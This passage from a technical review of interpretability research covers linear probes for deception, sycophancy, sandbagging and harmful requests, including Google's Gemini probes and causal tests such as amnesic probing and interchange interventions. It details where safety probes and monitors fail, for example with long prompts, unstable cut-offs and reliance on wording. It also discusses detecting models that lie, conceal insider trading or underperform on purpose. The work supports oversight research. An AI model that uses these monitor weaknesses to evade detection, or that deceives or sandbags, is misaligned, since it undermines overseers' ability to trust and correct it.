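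Transfer also depends on the model's training, and a probe that transfers well in one version of a model may do worse after further training. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B, which had no chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly.

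### Deception in other styles

Data can also change in style while the type of deception stays the same. Kumar trained probes on the factual questions and then had four sizes of Gemma 3 answer in eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. An instruction might be "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by a request to write like a pirate. On plain answers from the original data set, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 at every size. The averages over the eight styles were much lower:

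| Model size | Average AUC over eight styles |
|---|---|
| 1B | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.485 |

Kumar's explanation for the decline from 4B to 27B is that the larger models follow the style instructions better. When a model writes more like a pirate, its activations are less like the ones from plain text that the probe was trained on.

Kumar tested whether more varied training data would help by adding answers in four of the styles and testing the probes on the other four. The average AUC on the new styles was about 0.98 for both the 4B and the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the worse results in larger models were entirely due to narrow training data.

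The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the standard probes had already recovered most of the loss in the second experiment. These are the averages for the four styles held out from training:

| Model size | Standard probe, first experiment | Standard probe, second experiment | Probe trained on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

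Kumar attributes the difference between the 27B model's two standard probes to a change of layer, from 27 to 34, but doesn't explain the difference for the 4B model. If the layer is the reason, choosing a better one raised the 27B score by about 0.44, and varied training data added only 0.06. The 0.06 gain is still useful because it closed more than three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Sarcasm remained the hardest new style, with a score of about 0.93.

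It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had failed to lie and its response contained the correct answer. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as real lies. As Kumar acknowledges, they therefore seem to detect the instruction to lie. Every styled prompt still included such an instruction, so the probe trained on varied styles may only have become better at detecting it.

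The paper also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, because probes restricted to the direction along which the activations vary most had an AUC of only 0.61–0.80. However, a standard linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The lower scores show only that deception is not the main source of variation in the activations.

The transfer table at the start of this section is better evidence against a shared direction, though it may be flawed because each probe used the layer that was best for its own training data. Kumar retrained the probes of the two larger models at the best layer for each test set and found no improvement on average. However, the original probes' average transfer scores in this check, 0.71 at 12B and 0.60 at 27B, don't match the averages of about 0.58 and 0.42 in the published transfer tables.

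### Limiting a probe to directions that transfer

If a general direction exists, researchers might find it by limiting which directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play examples from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on new data. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on a report that conceals insider trading, 0.874 on a follow-up that asks the model to confirm what it did, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose.

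They then described the role-play activations by their first 100 principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the probe's score on labelled examples of the new data. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data, and they ran the final test on new examples not used in the search. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the test set.

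Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any of the new data. A language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice. These are the results for the two harder tests:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
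|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is weaker evidence for a shared deception direction than it looks, because a search with this much freedom could succeed without one. Even if the best directions for role-play and sandbagging were unrelated, about half of the 100 components would by chance have weights with the same sign in both, and the search could keep helpful ones and drop the others. Testing on held-out examples doesn't rule this out, because those examples come from the same data set that guided the search. A useful control would be to repeat the search for a concept unrelated to deception.

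The second row is more convincing because the language model chose the components without using the new data. Its choice closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the insider trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by how much the activations vary did worse on both. These results come from one model and one training set, and two of the three tests concern insider trading.

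Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found their directions without using the data sets on which they trained their probes. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as its ordinary assistant self and as 15 characters, eight deceptive ones such as a spin doctor and seven honest ones such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages, the first of which separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They then reduced every activation in five deception data sets to its values on the first three components and trained probes on those values. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

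Most cells off the diagonal improved, while some on the diagonal got worse. This trade-off is expected because a probe with only three numbers can't use every pattern in its training set, including those that work only in that set. The sycophancy data sets split into two groups. Probes transferred well within each group and poorly between them, although the character components also improved transfer between the groups.

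The sycophancy results are uncertain because the test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 sycophantic and 20 other examples, a probe that scores examples at random typically gets an AUC about 0.09 above or below 0.5. The largest gains also occurred where the original probe did worst, and low scores tend to rise on any second attempt.

Both studies prevent the probe from using most of the differences between its training examples. The character method also adds new data on many kinds of honest and dishonest speakers, so part of its benefit may come from that variety. The component method can use only the variation in the role-play examples, which may be why it helped so little with sandbagging.

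### Harmful requests

In data sets of harmful requests, the harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources, which makes wording an easy shortcut. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmless instructions in one collection, Alpaca, from harmful prompts in another. They then tested them on three new collections. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-70B:

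| Harmful training data | New examples from the same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each new collection contains only one class, so these accuracies don't measure the same thing as an AUC. An accuracy of 0.5% on HarmBench means the probe called almost every harmful prompt harmless. The probe's direction could be wrong, or the cut-off could be too high for these prompts. If most HarmBench prompts still scored higher than most Dolly prompts, the AUC would be good and a lower cut-off would fix the probe.

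Other experiments give better evidence that the probes had learned wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about bomb-making. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

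A classifier that only counts words was nearly as accurate as the probes on examples from the training sources. Wording was therefore enough to separate the training data, so the probes could have fit it without detecting anything else. Smith and colleagues had removed some of these wording cues from their training data, which may be why their dense probe did so much better.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) also trained probes on data that make wording less useful for detecting harm. The training set, XSTest, pairs harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. On new kinds of XSTest prompt, probes on four base models had AUCs of 0.878–0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On another dataset, OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to 0.669–0.840 and the text classifier's to 0.640. The probes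 still did better, but in one model by only 0.03.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (here, further training on text written by a stronger model). The probes' AUCs changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, although the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Changes at right angles to a probe's direction don't affect its scores, so part of the rotation may have had no effect. As in the truth experiments, the angle between two directions predicted transfer poorly.

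The cut-offs did not transfer between data sets. When Tsatsos set the cut-off to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench. This can happen even when the AUC stays high. Suppose harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones 0 in one data set, but 1 and −3 in another. The AUC is 1 in both, but a cut-off of 2 catches every harmful prompt in the first set and none in the second.

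With the probes' default cut-off, the base models' results on the new prompts were as follows:

| Type of prompt | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmful (OR-Bench) | 59–81% |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0–3% |

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. The number of false alarms can therefore change across successors even when the AUC is stable. A new cut-off could reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more harmful prompts because the two groups' scores overlap. The labels are another source of error, since they come from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

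### Long inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini models. One of the main problems was prompt length. The team trained most probes on short prompts, but users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them.

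A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the results. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5. On its own, the request averages 5. In a 900,000-token prompt whose other tokens all score −1, the average is about −0.9999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

An attention probe, such as the one Kantamneni and colleagues used, gives more weight to tokens that seem important. But in this example, even if each token in the request has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets only about 2% of the total weight. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt prevents this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a token with a misleadingly high score.

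The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average:

score = max over t of (Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), where j runs from t − 9 to t

Here *vⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *αⱼ* is its weight. A single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum, and text outside the window cannot dilute the request. The full design calculates such scores with ten sets of learned weights.

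The team tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts combined ordinary coding requests with similar code.

| Probe | Trained on long prompts | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score | No | 0.4% | 7.76% |
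| Windows of ten tokens | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. However, the activations for these prompts don't fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The window design was nearly as accurate without this cost. Kramár and colleagues chose the window design after comparing designs on the test data, so its results may be slightly optimistic.

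False alarms matter a lot at this scale. If one long prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a million prompts would contain 100 harmful ones. The window probe would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 12,300 harmless prompts. The team therefore also tested a system in which a larger language model checks the cases where the probe is uncertain. They stress that probes need varied training data as well as a better design to cope with other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

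### A missing direction or narrow training data

Some of these failures fit neither explanation. For the Gemini probes, changing how token scores were combined fixed most of the problem with long prompts, even though the training data had none. In Tsatsos's work, a cut-off failed on new data even though the probe still ranked examples better than chance. The near-zero accuracies Wang and colleagues report may have a similar cause.

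Among the failures that involve the probe's direction, narrow training data best explains those in which the concept stays the same and only the surface form of the text changes. The negation failures and the false alarms caused by phrasing are the clearest cases. The style experiments also support this explanation, if the concept is an instruction to lie. In all three cases, the probe could rely on a feature that correlated with the concept only in the training data.

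Probe results across different kinds of lies are harder to explain. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues is the main evidence for a general direction, but its training data included both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Suppose a network encodes factual falsehood along one direction and sycophantic lying along another, and each direction varies only in its own dataset. A probe that adds the two directions would work on both datasets even if the network had no common concept of lying, but it would fail on a third kind of lie encoded along a different direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such combinations.

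The joint probe has to rank true statements as more honest than false ones in ordinary data, but as less honest in the expectation-inverted data, where the prompt asks for dishonesty. A direction for literal truth can't do both, so the probe must use something else, such as a direction for breaking the user's expectations or a combination of directions that each vary in only some of the data.

Ying and colleagues argue that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones. They repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and deleted its direction, a method called null-space projection. Each of the first five directions predicted truth in every domain. After they removed the shared directions, the best remaining ones predicted truth in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. Their view fits the mixed results better than the view that there is a single truth direction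 or that each domain has an entirely separate one. The general direction isn't unique, however, since five perpendicular directions can each serve as one.

A stronger test would leave one kind of lying out of the training data and check whether the probe detects it as the number of other kinds grows. Accuracy on the omitted kind should keep rising if a general direction exists, but should stay near chance for some kinds if the probe combines separate directions. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others that ran a similar test for truth. Probes trained on one data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred robustly to new tasks. No comparable result exists for deception, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

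## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode a concept, even on new data, without the network using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander and others, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. The input brings many properties with it. A network that only judges whether reviews are positive still receives verbs as input, so a probe might recover their tense. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to intervene.

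### The removal test

The removal test checks whether a network does its own task worse once a concept is gone from its activations. The version that Elazar and colleagues call amnesic probing has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept at one layer, and delete its direction from every activation.
2. Repeat with new probes until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
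3. Let the network finish its computation from the altered activations, and measure how much worse it does at its own task.

If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion in step 1 is

a′ = a − (w · a) w

For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *a* is (5, 0), the reading along *w* is 3. Subtracting 3 times *w* leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose reading is 0. After this step every text has a reading of 0 along *w*, so the reading gives later layers no information. Deleting one direction rarely removes the concept, because other directions often predict it too. The first two steps are the null-space projection that Kumar and colleagues criticised as a way to erase concepts.

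Deleting directions unrelated to the concept can also harm a network, so researchers repeat the test with the same number of random directions. If deleting those does as much harm, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the concept.

### Grammar in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran the test on BERT, which predicts words from their context. They deleted six properties from its final activations, just before the step that predicts the word. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

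| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
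| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but deleting this information did not harm BERT. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are few for a correlation, though, and ranking them by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted, so the random control is essential. Deleting fine-grained part of speech did 44 percentage points more damage than the random deletion. For grammatical relations, the random deletion did nearly as much harm as the real one, so the evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs this property too.

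The results for phrases also depend on whether the words are hidden. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's training, BERT's accuracy started at about 58%. Deleting the directions for the ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use them to some extent after all. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 numbers in a BERT activation. Accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the deleted directions were the ones for grammatical relations or random ones.

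Newer methods delete far less. *LEACE* (2023) showed how to compute, in one step, a small change to the activations after which no linear probe can read the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with the older procedure by testing how well BERT predicts hidden words. In one comparison, BERT's accuracy started at 57.0%. The older procedure reduced it to 17.0%, but its random control reduced it even further, to 9.2%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 48.2% while the random control left it at 56.5%, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the property.

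*LEACE* also repeated the test for parts of speech one layer at a time. Deletion had a mild effect before layer 8 and the largest at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the network depends on it.

### Matching brackets

Nobody knows exactly how BERT should predict a word, so researchers can't check the test's result against the right answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a task with a known solution. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences such as ( [ { } ] ). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The main models used 20 types of bracket and chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2%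 of the time when it was ten or more positions after its opening bracket.

The researchers looked for the depth (how many brackets are open), the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the top of the stack. The predictions of linear probes correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and with the true distance at 0.35. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. The top of the stack could also be seen in the model's attention, the step in which each position gathers information from earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. In the second layer, the attention weight from a closing bracket to the top of the stack was at least 0.98.

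Deleting the depth directions had almost no effect. When the researchers masked the attention link to the top of the stack, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. These are the losses from deleting distance directions, out of 64 dimensions in total:

| Directions deleted | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
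| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth and distance but depends on the attention link. However, they tested depth and distance by deleting directions from the activations, and tested the link by masking it. Deleting the direction for the top of the stack also had a much smaller effect than masking the link. The model certainly needs information about the top of the stack, so the deletion test largely missed a quantity that the model uses, and it could have missed depth and distance in the same way.

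Another of their experiments suggests that the model did use depth and distance. When they removed the probes' directions only from the numbers that the second layer uses to calculate its attention weights, the weight on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The probes had read the output of the final layer, which comes after attention. If the researchers deleted the directions there, the deletion came too late to affect attention. The result of that deletion is good evidence that the model's last step doesn't need depth or distance, but not that the model never uses them.

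*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between what can be decoded and what is used in a pre-trained language model that had to predict sequences with a hidden state. Replacing the part of the activations that encoded the model's estimate of that state changed its predictions. Statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols were also easy to decode, but the model seemed not to use them when it needed to track the state.

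### A truth probe split into latents

A network can use a probe's direction without using everything the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the truth probe that Bürger and others published in 2024. The prompts told the model to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Deleting its whole direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction does affect behaviour.

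To find out where the effect came from, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to split the probe's score into a sum:

w · a ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here *zᵢ* is the value of latent *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. They ranked the latents by alignment, which is the size of *w* · *dᵢ*, and separately by influence, which is how much a small change in *zᵢ* would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 latents in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would give two or three. The researchers then deleted sets of 16 latents:

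| Latents deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest influence | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The best-aligned latents moved the probe's score three times as much as the latents high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't identify the latents that drive behaviour.

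The first row suggests that the paper's title is too strong. The researchers chose those latents without any information about the model's answers, and deleting them changed almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction. They took into account how active each latent was. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a value of 5 adds 1.5. Alignment is therefore a poor guide even to what the probe responds to.

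The influential latents also may not represent truth. Deleting the set that ranked high on both lists turned 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The deletion seems to have removed a push towards the word "True" more than knowledge of which statements are true. The main results come from one model and one layer.

### A perfect probe at every layer

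Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied whether ten models trained on both images and text use something learned from images when they reason about space in words. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text, and deleted the resulting direction while the model answered text-only questions.

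In Chameleon-7B, deleting the direction at layer 5 cut accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task, where the model must work out whether written instructions lead back to the start, and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. Deleting the direction at layer 20 had almost no effect on navigation. Yet a linear probe could tell navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers.

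The contrast is less striking than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the probe could rely on vocabulary, since only one task contains words such as "left" and "forward". Also, the probe detected which task the prompt came from, while the deletion removed the difference between text and images. To avoid the vocabulary problem, they trained other probes on navigation prompts alone. At layer 5, these could tell whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for guessing.

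BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, allows a closer comparison between probing and deletion. A probe that used only the understanding route's text–image direction distinguished the two tasks with 73% accuracy. Deleting that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than the others, but deleting the generation route's direction harmed them 16.8 points more.

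These experiments also improve on the usual random control. A random direction typically holds only a tiny part of an activation, so deleting it is a much smaller change than deleting a direction with large readings. For Chameleon-7B, the researchers scaled 20 random deletions to remove as much of the activation as the real one. None changed the gap between the two tasks as much as the real deletion did.

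But the effect may not be purely a loss of spatial reasoning. In related tests, Chameleon-7B started at only 41% on the navigation questions, which have two possible answers. Emu3, another of the models, fell from 42% to 0%. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the models often stopped giving a valid answer.

### Damage to other information

A drop in performance shows that the deletion removed something the network needs, but that may not be the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how often this happens, using BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". BERT has to choose "locks" because "boy" is singular. An ideal intervention would change the grammatical number of "boy" but not of "keys".

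To check this, the researchers trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target. For a deletion, the ideal result is a probe that can't decide between singular and plural, so with *p* as its probability for "singular",

completeness = 1 − 2 |p − 0.5|

Selectivity, in yet another sense of the word, measures how little the reading of the other noun changed. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. These are the best results for four of the six methods at BERT's final layer:

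| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Deletes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes singular to plural or back, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes singular to plural or back, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Every method disturbed the other noun to some extent, and stronger settings disturbed it more. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods were best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best in the last three.

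Research on logical validity faces the same difficulty, because a direction can change a model's validity judgements without representing validity. Klein cites a 2026 study by Sudheendra and Srivastava, *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, which applies causal tests to language models' representations of validity. A valid argument can have an implausible conclusion, but models tend to confuse validity with plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that adding a plausibility direction biases a model's validity judgements, and that adding a validity direction biases its plausibility judgements.

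### Why no effect does not prove disuse

If deleting a concept doesn't change the network's behavior, the deletion may have left the concept in place. In the results of Canby and colleagues, a completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe was still about 83% confident in one answer. Some of this confidence may be misplaced, because every English noun has a grammatical number, so the probe had not been trained on activations like the altered ones and may have been guessing. A confident guess lowers the score even if no information about number remains.

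AlterRep gives stronger evidence that deletion understates what BERT uses. It starts from the same probes as null-space projection but pushes each activation to the other side of the probes' boundaries. BERT was originally right on 98.6% of the sentences, and at most settings AlterRep made it wrong on nearly all of them. Null-space projection had a smaller and less consistent effect. Benchmarks that swap concept values between inputs also avoid deletion. However, a strong push can produce activations that no real text would.

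A deletion test can also find no effect because researchers deleted the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues first found no effect from deleting the text–image direction in Chameleon-30B, across 19 combinations of layers and strengths, but they had calculated that direction without passing real images through the model. When they recalculated it with images, deleting it in the middle layers cut navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left performance on the logic task almost unchanged. Similar doubts apply to *Representation Without Control* (2026), which could read a concept from a Gemma model's activations but could not control the model's answers by steering. The paper does not establish whether this failure is specific to numerical answers, to the concept or to Gemma.

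Finally, another part of the network may compensate for the deletion. Suppose a network stores a concept in two places, and a later layer uses whichever reading is larger. If the readings are equal, deleting either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that the network uses neither.

Sharma and colleagues found a case like this when they trained four small transformers to match verbs to their subjects. In three of them, masking the second layer's attention link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers masked both links.

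BERT can also recover deleted information. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) reports that when Elazar and colleagues deleted a property in early layers, a probe could often find it again in later ones. This is probably because BERT also encodes the property nonlinearly, and linear deletion doesn't remove that encoding. The recovery could explain why deleting parts of speech before layer 8 did so little harm.

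Deleting a direction in many places at once makes it harder for the network to compensate. To study how a language model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) deleted a single direction at every position in the text, including where the model stores its first answer and where it reads that answer back. In 19 chat models, at most 15% of the influence remained, compared with at least 75% after deleting a random direction. Changing the activation at only one layer had accounted for between 13% and 87% of the influence, depending on the model.

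## Whether the features found control the right behaviour

Deleting a direction can show that a network depends on it, but not what the direction controls. A direction that seems to hold a city's country might also hold its language and continent, and deleting it would then damage the network's answers about all three. A more precise test is to change the direction's value and check whether only the answer about the country changes.

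### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

The usual way to do this is an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching in which part of an activation takes the value it has for another input. Suppose researchers believe that a language model stores a city's country along one direction at a certain layer. They can test this in four steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at "Tokyo".
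2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and pause at "Paris" in the same layer.
3. Replace the reading along the supposed country direction with Tokyo's reading, keep the rest of the activation, and let the model finish. It should now answer "Japan".
4. Make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French".

If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the activation after the swap is

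a′ = a_Paris + (v · a_Tokyo − v · a_Paris) v

For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8), and let the activations be (5, 0) for Paris and (0, 10) for Tokyo. The readings along *v* are 3 for Paris and 8 for Tokyo. Adding 5 times *v* to the Paris activation gives (8, 4), whose reading is also 8. If the model represents the country along several perpendicular directions, researchers swap the reading along each of them.

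The model itself computes Tokyo's reading for a real city, whereas deletion or strong steering often produces values that it would not compute for any real city. The combination can still be unnatural, since no real city shares Tokyo's country and matches Paris in everything else.

### Effect and isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores these swaps in two ways. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the answer about the target attribute to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the answers about other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the average of the two.

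This table uses made-up numbers, with ten swaps for each question:

| Part swapped | Country changes | Language stays | Continent stays | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supposed country direction | 8 | 9 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

As in the causal editing tests by Korznikov and colleagues, doing nothing scores 0.5.

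However, changing one attribute should sometimes change another. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so a network that works out the continent from the country should change both answers. This would count as a failure on the isolation score. Huang, Wu and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate in a given model.

### The first comparisons

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its 3,552 cities, for example, have six attributes each. The researchers tested Llama2-7B by swapping parts of the activation at the last token of each name, and reported the best layer. They tested each method on either new names or new prompts.

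The best-scoring methods used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the swaps themselves. It starts with random directions, makes a swap, and compares the model's answer with the one it should give. For the Paris–Tokyo swap, the loss is

loss = −log p("Japan")

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives "Japan" after the swap. Training adjusts the directions to lower this loss and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A multi-task version adds a second loss, −log p("French"), for the language question, so it trains directly for both effect and isolation.

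| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents that predict the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe | Directions that predict the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons | A selection learned from swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Directions learned from swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
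| Multi-task DAS | Directions learned from swaps, with both losses | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Because the researchers mostly used questions that the model already answered correctly, changing nothing would score about 50%. The probe scored about that, and the autoencoder slightly less. Both methods used correlation to choose what to swap. The autoencoder was also small by later standards, with 16,384 latents and 100,000 training sentences for each type of name. It reconstructed activations imperfectly, so using it for a swap could change answers that should have stayed the same.

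Even the best scores are modest. Multi-task DAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that trained on attribute labels or swaps had trouble with the same pairs. This suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together, and that the methods only partly explain the low scores.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, gave autoencoders a better chance. They used four published autoencoders and selected the latents by the effects of swaps instead of by correlation. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. These are the results for changing the country at layer 1:

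| Units | Country changes | Continent stays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Best autoencoder (top-k) | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Worst autoencoder (standard ReLU) | 49% | 36% | 43% |

At layer 5, the best autoencoder scored 70% and the neurons 73%. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only one of the four autoencoders could match the neurons and that none came close to DAS.

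Matching the neurons was probably not much of an achievement. To change the country, the learned selection swapped 89% of the neurons, nearly the whole activation. Such a swap would almost always change the country, and it would keep the continent correct whenever the two cities are on the same continent. Many of the neurons' successes at keeping the continent correct may have come from such pairs.

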